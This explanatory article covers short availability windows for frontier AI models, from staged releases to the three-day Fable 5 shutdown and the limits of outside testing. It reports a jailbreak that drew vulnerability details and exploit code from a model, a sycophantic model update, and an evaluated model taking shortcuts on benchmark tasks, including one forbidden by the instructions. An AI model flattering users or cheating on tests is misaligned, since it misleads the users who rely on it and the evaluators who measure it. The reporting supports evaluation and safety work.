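# Short public availability windows for frontier AI models: evaluation, copying and restricted access

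## How AI models are opened, limited and withdrawn

Developers of large AI models decide who can use each model, how, and for how long. These decisions draw the most attention for frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers sometimes open a frontier model to the public and shut off access within days, or give a small approved group access weeks or months before the public.

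A model's availability window is the time between its opening to the public and the restriction or end of that access. During the window, outside testers send the model requests and study the replies to learn what it can do and where it fails. Copiers also send requests, but they keep the replies, because text from a strong model is good training material for a weaker one. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation. It requires no access to the teacher's inner workings, only a large number of exchanges (each a request and its reply). Testers and copiers use the same days of access, so the question is how much each group can do before the window closes.

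### What a developer can take back

A trained model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without the developer. The developer can publish the file for anyone to download, or keep it on its own servers and let people use the model remotely. Remote users reach the model either in an app, such as a chat window, or through an API (application programming interface), which lets outside programs send requests to the model and receive its replies.

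In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) describes a model's weights as both information and a tool. People can inspect, copy and pass on the file, and on the right computer they can use it to write essays or sort social media posts. An API lets people use the tool without giving them the information. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

Only a model that the developer runs itself can really be withdrawn. The developer can stop running it for one customer or for everyone, and no one outside is left with a working copy. It can also take smaller steps, such as logging requests, limiting how many each account sends, or disabling a single ability that proves dangerous. None of these controls work once someone has downloaded the model. The holder no longer needs the developer and can give copies to others, so a single bad decision to publish creates a worldwide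 risk with no end date, as Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) warned in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*.

Once a model's weights are public, users can also remove its safeguards. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, counted thousands of altered versions of advanced open models on the sharing site Hugging Face whose safety guardrails had been deliberately removed. The NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, noted in its report on open weights that developers are less able to monitor a model that users run on their own machines. Takedown requests may still have some effect on very large or heavily used models, since those are more likely to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can be contacted.

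Developers have tried partial releases, with poor results. Researchers at Microsoft worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. As Shevlane pointed out, users could either get no text at all or find substitute code online and get everything. Approving downloaders one by one has also failed. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers case by case, and they were on the open internet about a week after it began taking requests, according to Brammer (2023), in *How Does Access Impact Risk?*. In 2022 Stability AI first ran its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own machines and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, according to Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. Two leaks don't establish how often such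 restrictions fail, especially since successful ones go unreported. Still, once outsiders have the weights, even a vetted group, the developer cannot get them back.

### Six degrees of access

"Open" and "closed" are too coarse to describe most launches. Solaiman's scale has six levels and Brammer's has seven, and both sort models mainly by which parts outsiders can access. For short windows, who those outsiders are matters just as much. The order below uses both criteria, running from internal use through invited testers, trusted access, paying customers and the general public to published weights.

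With internal use, only the developer's staff can run the model. In principle they can examine all of it, including the weights and training data, although some companies deny most of their own employees access. The public knows what the company chooses to announce, which may be nothing or a few favorable samples.

In pre-release testing, a developer invites outside firms, academics or government bodies to examine a model before the public can use it. Their access depends on their agreement with the developer. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) describes a hypothetical company that gives a government safety institute the model's weights, lets trusted researchers retrain the model through an API, and offers the public a chat window. Testers spend much of their time on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full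 ability through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the tester ran out of time. Independence is also a problem, because the developer chooses the testers and can drop them. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral board to decide who gets early access, partly so that auditors need not fear losing it over an unflattering result.

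Trusted access means access, often with fewer safeguards, for users who want the model for their own work and whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. A defender looking for holes in a bank's software asks many of the same questions as an attacker, and a filter that stops one will stop the other, so the developer checks the person and loosens the filter. The AI company Anthropic did this in June 2026, when it offered one underlying model under two names: Claude Fable 5 for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. If such a group gets access before anyone else, it has a head start, a period when approved defenders have a capability that attackers lack. "Trusted" can be loosely defined, however. In 2024 Kembery and Reed complained that the safety framework of OpenAI, another leading developer,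 referred to restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for who qualified.

Paying customers can use the model through an API or a subscription without having to explain why they want it. They can send thousands of requests, build products on the model, and sometimes fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples while it stays on the developer's servers. They receive the model's replies but not its weights. The developer may also use a classifier, a smaller model that screens requests or replies for forbidden or sensitive subjects. If a request is flagged, the system may refuse it or use a fallback, in which a weaker model answers instead. With a fallback, some of a tester's results may describe the weaker model rather than the one they meant to test.

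API access alone can still reveal details about a model. Solaiman mentions that EleutherAI, an open research collective, used a testing tool on OpenAI's API to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models behind it, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

Access for everyone usually comes through a free app. Far more people, with far more varied habits, can try the model this way, but they can only enter text and read the responses. Solaiman judged this kind of access limiting for outside research. In discussions of availability windows, "public" covers both free users and paying customers, because neither group has to pass a check of identity and purpose.

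Publishing a model's weights is the most open form of release. Users can run the model offline, inspect it, retrain it and remove its safeguards without the developer seeing any of this, which makes this form of release the best for research but the worst for oversight. In practice, hardware limits who can run the largest models, since they will not run on an ordinary computer.

The ladder roughly orders launches by how many people get access and how hard the step is to undo, but it is a poor guide to how much any one person can do. A vetted security firm using a model without filters has access to more dangerous abilities than a free user two rungs further up. Kembery and colleagues made a related complaint about describing access as a "spectrum", which can suggest that uses and risks grow in proportion as more components become available.

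### Narrowing and widening

A developer can move a model to a more open or more restricted level of access. Kembery and Reed called a decision to extend access a "roll-forward" and a decision to retract it a "roll-back". They wanted companies to commit in advance to the conditions for each.

In a narrowing window, a model is open to the public first and restricted later. Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 for all customers three days after launch, as explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Restricting access stops new requests but does not erase earlier replies, so copiers keep the outputs they stored and testers keep their results. Losing access is a particular problem for testers, who usually need to rerun a test to check a surprising result.

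In a staged release, a developer opens a model first to a restricted group and then to successively larger ones, with a decision before each step. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited set of organisations in April 2026 and put a model of the same class on general sale in June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) puts the gap at under three months. A developer can keep a restricted tier after opening access to the public. In September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general release and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners.

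Whether access widens or narrows over time affects who learns what about a model, and when. If a developer starts with a few known users and opens the model to the public later, it gets weeks of evidence from those users first, and copiers among the general public have nothing to work with until the model opens. Independent testers outside the chosen group also have to wait. If the model starts out public and is restricted later, those testers can use it from the start, but they compete with everyone else and often don't know how long they have.

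### GPT-2 and the origin of staged release

Staged release began with GPT-2, which OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and is weak by present standards. It needed a few tries to produce a good passage and sometimes described fires burning under water. Its text was still better than that of any earlier model of its kind, and OpenAI decided to withhold the full model.

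*Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model because people might use it to generate deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale, including fake news articles, impersonation and spam. The announcement does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", which is still associated with the decision. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, wrote that it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that some researchers could rebuild the model themselves. In the meantime, it published a small version with 124 million parameters.

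In February, OpenAI simply withheld the full GPT-2 model. It began a staged release in May, when it published a version with 355 million parameters and shared two larger ones privately with partners in AI and security. It published a 774-million-parameter version in August and the full model in November. (OpenAI's early posts give the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.) *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, described the pauses between releases as time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* later summarized the aim as an effort to gain time.

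OpenAI's nine-month staged release of GPT-2 produced some findings. Partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10, and the average rose from 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version to 6.72 for the 774-million one and 6.91 for the full model. In its November post, OpenAI cited the small size of that last increase as a reason to release the full model. This argument is weak, because if each stage only has to look safe compared with the one before, a developer can reach almost any level of risk by taking small enough steps. Another partner, a centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute, showed that it could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

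OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and added that it could not be aware of every threat. The caution may have worked, or the risk may have been small from the start, and the result fits both explanations equally well.

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), written the day after the model was announced, described the academic reaction as largely negative, with complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted media attention. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) found opinion split over whether the staged release was a smart precaution or a publicity stunt. The more damaging objection was that others could copy the model. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though nobody had yet published a full-size model.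 The engineer Chip Huyen, quoted in The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, thought the staged release was of little use for this reason and saw its value, if any, in the precedent it set.

According to The Decoder, gradual release did not catch on, and companies chose instead to test a model, add safeguards and then release it. Yet Solaiman's survey of releases up to 2022 shows that language models became more closed after GPT-2, especially powerful ones from large companies. Both can be true because the method of release changed. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages, by size, and each stage put another set of weights on the internet permanently, so OpenAI could only decide whether to publish the next one. With GPT-3, in 2020, it kept the weights and gave approved users access through an API. Shevlane attributed this partly to commercial motives and partly to fear of mass-produced disinformation.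 The API let OpenAI admit users gradually, monitor what they did and revoke their access.

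## Why some models are public for only days

Since 2022, several developers have ended public access to a model within days of launch. Some did so because of a government order, a shortage of computing capacity or a fault that appeared once people used the model. Others had planned from the start to offer public access for a limited time.

No developer appears to have announced a frontier model that would be public for exactly seven days, though a week is a convenient reference length for working out what testers or copiers could do. Claude Fable 5 was open for three days in June 2026, and a disguised test version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was open for eleven days in April 2025. The closest thing to a seven-day window was Anthropic's offer to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions at no extra charge from 1 to 7 July 2026. Subscribers could have kept using the model after that by paying for each use,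 and Anthropic extended the offer.

### A government order: Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its classifiers passed requests about hacking and some other subjects to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The less restricted Mythos 5 went only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend important software. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive covering both models. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

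Export controls are legal limits on the goods and technology that a country's companies may pass to foreigners. This directive required Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the two models, including its own foreign employees. The order still allowed Americans to use the models, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore switched both models off for everyone, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models kept running.

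The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they need internal controls for nationality. If Anthropic had already put such controls in place, it might have suspended access only for foreigners.

The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. In a statement that day, Anthropic wrote that it understood the problem to be a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud computing backer, had prompted Fable 5 to identify a number of security flaws in software. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's security team told the White House about the jailbreak, according to reporting cited by InfoQ (2026).

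Officials were already nervous about this family of models. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had warned that hackers could exploit Mythos's skill at finding software flaws. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes the White House adviser David Sacks complaining that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". Fable 5 was the same kind of model with filters in front of it, so anyone who took the weapon comparison literally had reason to worry about a hole in the filters. Still, Sacks presented the block as temporary and said he hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable to general release as soon as possible.

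Anthropic's main reply was that Amazon had found only a minor jailbreak. The company classifies jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor one gets a borderline request past a filter that Anthropic deliberately made overcautious, a narrow harmful one unlocks a single dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. On 12 June, Anthropic said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It described the vulnerabilities in the demonstration as simple, minor and already known.

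Over the next two weeks it reviewed Amazon's report and tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, all found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration. On this evidence, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other public models.

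Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it wanted access to its product restored. Its statement of 12 June also made the finding sound milder than its post of 30 June, which was the first to describe the exploit code. But outside experts had come to the same view. Alex Stamos, a Stanford University security expert and former chief security officer at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. He said in Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the action, and that it was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do" if the administration really wanted to beat China.

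The comparison with other models covers what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5, but not what a more determined attacker might have got by building on the same technique. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, even in a bug bounty with more than 1,000 hours of testing. However, Anthropic had reported in its launch post that the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak within a brief testing period. The government therefore had some grounds for caution, but the public evidence for a shutdown is weak.

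Anthropic also objected on principle to recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak. It wrote that no developer today appears able to make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so such a rule would halt practically every new launch. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process, set out in law and based on technical facts. President Trump had signed an executive order on vetting frontier models earlier that month, but participation was voluntary, officials had not finished the framework, and nobody had agreed how severe a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model.

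At the end of June, Anthropic proposed a scale for this, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could get hold of the technique

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's bypass scores low on the first point and probably on the second. The other two scores could be higher, because the technique amounts to asking a model to read some code and fix it, which takes little skill and which other people could easily stumble on. The proposal doesn't specify how to weigh an easy trick with a small payoff against a difficult one with a large payoff, which is roughly what the two sides disagreed about in June.

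Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5's return to a small group of US cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" in daily negotiations, but his letter did not cover Fable 5, according to the newsletter *GPT-5.6 arrives, but only for approved partners*. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if the government cared mostly about who was using the model, since the approved organisations were few and known. The same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to approved customers at the administration's request. The newsletter noted frustration among allied governments, which suddenly depended on American approval for access to frontier models.

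The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By Anthropic's dates the outage lasted 19 days, though press accounts put it at two or three weeks, depending on when they appeared. During the outage, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that Lutnick's letter also records commitments by Anthropic to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

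Researchers at the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested both the old safeguards and the new ones and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the department's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards in place when the department issued its order, which makes the shutdown harder to explain.

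### Too little computing capacity

Each reply from a model takes time on expensive chips, many of which developers also need to train their next models. Flat-rate subscriptions make a shortage harder to manage, because someone who uses the model all day pays the same as someone who opens it twice a week. API customers pay by the token, a word or piece of a word, so their bills grow with their use. A developer short of chips therefore has good reason to limit subscribers first and leave the API open.

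Under Anthropic's launch plan for Fable 5, subscribers got the model at no extra cost for two weeks, after which they would have to buy usage credits at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. API customers got full access from the first day. In its launch post, the company wrote that it expected demand to be "very high, and difficult to predict". It promised to extend the included period if capacity allowed and hoped to make Fable 5 a standard part of subscriptions later.

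The export controls interrupted that offer after three days. When the model returned, Anthropic started a new period of included access with tighter terms, then repeatedly changed the end date.

| When Anthropic announced it | What subscribers got |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 included through 22 June |
| 30 June | Included 1–7 July, for up to half of a subscriber's weekly usage limit |
| 7 July | Same terms, through 12 July |
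| 12 July | Same terms, through 19 July |
| By 18 July | From 20 July, a standard part of the dearer plans only, for up to half the weekly limit |

The July extensions came very late. Android Authority (2026) reported that Anthropic announced the first hours before the model was due to leave standard subscriptions. Anthropic probably announced the next one before its deadline too, which was midnight at the end of 12 July in California. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog on AI, quoted the announcement in a post dated 12 July. Free Press Journal (2026), an Indian outlet, placed it in the early hours of 13 July, after the deadline, but probably confused time zones.

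By then the shortage of chips may not have been the deciding factor. OpenAI had made its GPT-5.6 models generally available on 9 July, and the strongest of them, Sol, came close to Fable 5 on several independent tests while costing much less per task. Willison argued in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* that this competition had made Anthropic's plan untenable, since few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without the company's best model. Free Press Journal noted that Anthropic had not publicly tied the extensions to its rivals or explained them in detail. The company may have found more chips, or demand may have been lower than it had feared. Either way, the limit was less firm than it looked in June. A company short of chips still chooses which customers and projects get them, and it can change that choice when a competitor appears.

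Subscribers on the cheaper plans lost their included use of Fable models when the offer ended just before midnight Pacific time on 19 July. Anyone on the Pro plan or a standard Team seat has since had to pay for these models by use, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*. Eligible customers on those plans received a one-time credit of $100, which buys at most two million tokens of output. API access continued throughout July at the usual price, so testers and copiers who paid by the token kept their access.

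Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after launching its Kimi K3 model. Closing subscriptions protects the service for existing subscribers but shuts out anyone who had not yet signed up, including outside testers who waited for the first reviews.

### Faults found after launch

Developers have withdrawn some models quickly because the public found problems that the developers had missed or underestimated. The best-known early case is Galactica, which Meta put online as a demo on 15 November 2022. Meta had trained it on scientific papers, textbooks and reference works to summarise research, solve equations and draft encyclopedia articles. Visitors soon got it to write fluent nonsense in the style of a scientific article, including a history of bears in space and references to papers that did not exist. The site warned that the output could be unreliable, but criticism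 continued, and Meta took the demo down on 17 November.

Meta had also published the model's weights, which stayed available, so closing the demo mainly limited the number of users and the damage to Meta's reputation.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and three days later it began restoring the earlier version after users found the new one absurdly agreeable. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their negative emotions. According to the newsletter *Alibaba outdoes itself with latest open models*, the update combined several changes that together weakened the main signal OpenAI used to reward good answers in training. One of these changes was a new signal based on user feedback, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

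The update had done well in OpenAI's offline evaluations and in a limited trial with real users, but those tests evidently did not measure flattery well enough to stop the launch. A few days of public use by very many people can reveal more about a fault like this than careful testing by a few, but all those people receive the faulty answers in the meantime.

### Planned time limits

A few developers have deliberately opened a model for a limited time. On 1 December 2025 DeepSeek (2025), another Chinese developer, released V3.2-Speciale alongside its standard V3.2. DeepSeek reported that Speciale reached gold-medal level in international mathematics and programming contests, but it used far more tokens per task. The company left Speciale out of its ordinary chat service and offered it through a temporary API address that included the expiry date, 15 December. It said the purpose was to support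 "community evaluation & research".

DeepSeek took little risk in ending that access, because it had also published the weights. The download is 690 gigabytes, and its licence lets people use and alter the model freely (Willison, 2025, *DeepSeek-V3.2*). The deadline capped DeepSeek's costs, but it would not have worked as a safety measure, because people could still run the weights they had downloaded.

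OpenRouter, a service that offers many developers' models through one API, tested GPT-4.1 publicly so that it and the developer could see how people used the model and where it fell short. On 3 April 2025 it opened a free model named Quasar Alpha and said only that it came from "one of the model labs". In *"Stealth" model* (2025), OpenRouter asked users for feedback and warned them that it would log all requests and replies. OpenRouter's *Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha Reveal* (2025), of 14 April, identified Quasar Alpha and a second test model, Optimus Alpha, as early versions of GPT-4.1. OpenRouter retired both free versions at once. It returned an error to programs that still sent requests to them, because switching those programs automatically to the paid model could have run up bills without their owners noticing.

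DeepSeek said it wanted outside evaluation, and OpenRouter said it and its partner wanted feedback and data on real use. Other suggested motives for a timed launch are inferences.

One obvious reason to make a model public for only days is publicity. A deadline gives people a reason to try the model right away, and releasing it anonymously gets them guessing about who made it. A short release could also help prove what the model can do. A developer that claims gold-medal results may want sceptics, investors or possible customers to check them, without committing chips to the model for months. A few days could be enough for this, provided outsiders choose the questions and the developer does not quietly change the model partway through.

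A time limit could also be meant to reduce misuse by giving attackers less time to find and use a jailbreak. This is the weakest of the motives. The government heard about Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 within three days of the public launch, and serious attackers would presumably concentrate their work in whatever period the model was available. A short window does reduce the total number of harmful requests a model answers, but if the model can help with a single very damaging attack, that total matters less than whether anyone succeeds once.

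### Announced and sudden endings

Two windows of the same length can have different effects, depending on whether people know the end date in advance. Ordinary users who know the date can finish what they are doing, save their work and compare a replacement with the old model before it goes. Fable 5's customers had no such chance on 12 June, because Anthropic received the order late on a Friday and shut the model off the same day. Companies that had begun building it into their products had to fall back on an older model.

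An announced end date only helps if people can rely on it. According to Free Press Journal, many Fable 5 subscribers welcomed each extension in July but complained about the pattern, because they wanted to know where the model would stand in their plans. Anyone who rushed a project to meet the 7 July deadline did so unnecessarily. After two or three extensions, users can reasonably start to ignore the date, and they will then be almost as unprepared for an ending that comes on schedule as for a sudden one.

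Outside testers' results are more trustworthy when the testers know in advance how long they will have the model. Suppose a tester expects seven days and plans five days of new tests, then two days of repeating the surprising ones. If the developer closes the model after day three, the tester has run three-fifths of the tests and repeated none. If the developer had announced a three-day window, the tester could have spent two days on a smaller set and the third on repeats, which would have produced fewer but more reliable results. A quiet rollback can also mislead testers, because someone who reruns a question under the same model name may unknowingly be using a different version. OpenRouter's error message at least made it clear that the model was gone.

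Closing a model without warning hurts copiers less than evaluators, because each exchange a copier stores is usable training material by itself, while a half-finished test loses value. A copier who planned to collect at a steady rate for seven days and lost access after three would still have about 43% of the intended data. A sudden closure mostly hurts copiers who started late or went slowly to avoid attention, whereas a known deadline lets them plan, for instance by opening more accounts at the start. Surprise works best the first time, because copiers who have seen a frontier model withdrawn after three days have reason to collect as fast as they can from the first hour of the next launch.

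On its own, this is a reason to announce the date, but security can be a reason not to. If a developer or government believes that attackers already have a working jailbreak, a week's notice gives them a week to use it. A compromise would be to close the model to the public at once and let known testers finish their work. Anthropic could not simply have done that in June, because the directive also covered foreign testers and the company had to work out who was foreign. Mythos 5 returned two weeks later in roughly this way, with government approval and for a short list of organisations, but those organisations were defending software and networks, not checking Anthropic's claims about its model.

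## What outside testers can learn in a few days

One day after the release of Claude Fable 5, Compagna (2026) published the model's results on 200 coding tasks in *Claude Fable 5*, for the software security company Endor Labs. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models handle long tasks, usually needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, running the tasks should in theory take only about a day of that. METR spends most of the remaining time learning how to use the model and checking what it did, and a short availability window leaves less time for both.

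### From account to publication

Both organisations used a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The account a tester needs to run one on a public model is quick to open, but rate limits, which cap how much text an account can send and receive per minute, may slow the work down a lot. METR's evaluation consists of about 1,000 runs. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* gives an average of about 1.3 million tokens per run for Fable 5 on office tasks such as legal and banking work. At that average, 1,000 runs would use 1.3 billion tokens. Finishing them in a day would require a limit of about 900,000 tokens a minute. With a limit of 200,000, they would take four and a half days.

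The tester also has to adapt the test software to the new model. *Claude Fable 5*, by the hobbyist 3h4x (2026), reports that Fable 5 returned an error whenever a program explicitly switched off its step-by-step reasoning. That is easy to fix, but a tester who misses it may record the errors as wrong answers.

The next step is elicitation, which METR does on a small practice set, separate from the tasks that count. It picks a harness, the software that gives a model tools and passes information back and forth, and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. The choice of harness strongly affects results. When Fable 5 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding program, its code passed Compagna's hidden security tests on 19% of tasks. Compagna (2026), in *Claude Fable 5, take two*, repeated the test in a rival program, Cursor, and got 29%.

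The difference can be much larger. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one made by OpenAI (Willison, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*). OpenAI's harness let the model keep its earlier reasoning between requests. OpenAI also got a better result than the test's organisers with GPT-5.6 Sol by changing two settings. The Decoder reported that François Chollet, who created the test, described "a lot of back and forth with OpenAI" over how to test its models. A low score from the first week may therefore reflect the tester's software more than the model.

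The main run is the easiest step to speed up, because the tasks are independent and can run at the same time. Compagna allowed 40 minutes for each task, so 200 tasks could have taken up to 133 hours, or five and a half days, one after another, but they take a few hours in parallel. METR runs every task six times, and it often has to restart runs because its own systems break or a task turns out to be faulty. Testing several effort levels, which control how long a model reasons, multiplies the work again. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports ARC-AGI-3 results at only one level and gives "the short testing window" as the reason.

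The tester must then check whether the model did the work itself. Compagna confirmed cheating on 38 of the 200 tasks in the first test. On 33 of them, Fable 5 had apparently memorised the published fix during training. On one of these, it reproduced 34 lines of the original exactly, including an odd comment. On four other tasks it found a finished copy of the code elsewhere on the test machine, and on one it looked up the answer in the project's history, which the instructions had forbidden. Compagna removed all 38 cases from the scores. METR searches for such shortcuts with software and by hand, and several people review the suspicious runs before it finalises the scores and publishes.

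Adding computers and reviewers shortens the main run and the checking, but the steps still have to happen in order. Elicitation has to come before the main run, or the tester will measure the model in the wrong harness, and the final scores have to wait for the review. In a seven-day window, a careful tester might spend a day on access and software, two on elicitation, two on the main run and its restarts, and two on checking. The checking can continue after the model is gone because it uses stored records, but testers can't rerun any broken tasks they find by then.

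### Seven days in numbers

Suppose a model passes 50 of 100 tasks. Another 100 tasks of the same kind would probably give a slightly different score. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the pass rate and n is the number of tasks. Here it is √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the true rate is plausibly between 40% and 60%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

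Repeating the same tasks makes a score only slightly more precise. METR found that on tasks of about two hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent succeeds half the time on that last third, running each of 100 such tasks six times instead of once reduces the standard error only from 5 percentage points to about 4.2, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the set. Repeats still help protect against an unlucky run. Ruby on Rails (2026), a web software project with its own benchmark, runs each task three times. Fable completed around 95% of tasks in its preliminary runs but "got unlucky in the official run".

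Small test sets also make rankings seem more certain than they are. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, Fable 5 scored 88% and GPT-5.5 about 75%. The gap in the headline of The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* is accurate, but it amounts to only five or six problems because the tier has 43. The standard error on Fable 5's score alone is about 5 points.

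Some uncertainty would remain however long the window stayed open. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a human) that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) published a researcher's estimate that the error bars have historically been a factor of about two in each direction, and wider for recent models. The researcher had no idea whether the true figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, a problem that calls for harder tasks rather than extra days with the model.

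Testers need many trials to find rare behaviour. If a model does something once in 1,000 trials on average, the chance of seeing it at least once in n trials is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That chance is only 63% after 1,000 trials and reaches 95% after about 3,000. A program can easily run 3,000 short questions in a day, but long tasks get expensive. At 1.3 million tokens a run and Fable 5's input price of $10 per million, 3,000 runs cost about $39,000, not counting discounts for repeated text or the higher price of output.

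Even then, the tester has learned little about how common the behaviour is. Three sightings in 3,000 trials are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 3 per thousand. The tester also has to put the model in the right situation and recognise the behaviour when it appears. A rate of one in 1,000 is not very rare for a product with millions of users. To have the same chance of catching a behaviour that occurs once in a million trials, a tester needs three million trials.

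Proving high reliability is just as demanding. A tester needs about 300 straight passes to be confident that a model succeeds more than 99% of the time, because a model with a success rate of exactly 99% would pass 300 tasks in a row about once in 20 attempts. If just 2% of the tasks are faulty, a perfect model can't score above 98%. METR says it doesn't publish 99% time horizons partly because it would need many more tasks.

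A short window limits how many long tasks a tester can run one after another. Seven days allow five 30-hour runs in sequence. A tester can start a hundred such runs at once, but can use the results of one run to redesign the next only about four times. Epoch AI (2026) gives each model one attempt, with 72 hours of working time, at each problem in a benchmark of unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Two such attempts fit into a week in sequence. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, spent over a week on one genomics project, so an outsider could not repeat that project in a seven-day window.

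Studies of people are slower still. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a model raises the share of people who complete a task from 50% to 60%, researchers need almost 400 people in each of two groups. They could recruit participants and get ethical approval in advance if the developer announced the launch date. Even then, they could not observe in a week whether people lose skills or become dependent on a model after months of use.

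In a week, outside testers can therefore measure benchmark scores to within several points, find failures that occur in one trial out of 20 or 50, and detect large differences between models. With luck, they can also find a rarer fault, but they can't determine how often it occurs or show that a model is free of it.

### Testing Fable 5 through its filters

With Fable 5, testers also had to work out which model they were testing. Classifiers screened requests for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. In Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests instead. The API, which most professional testers use, refused them unless the tester had turned on the same fallback.

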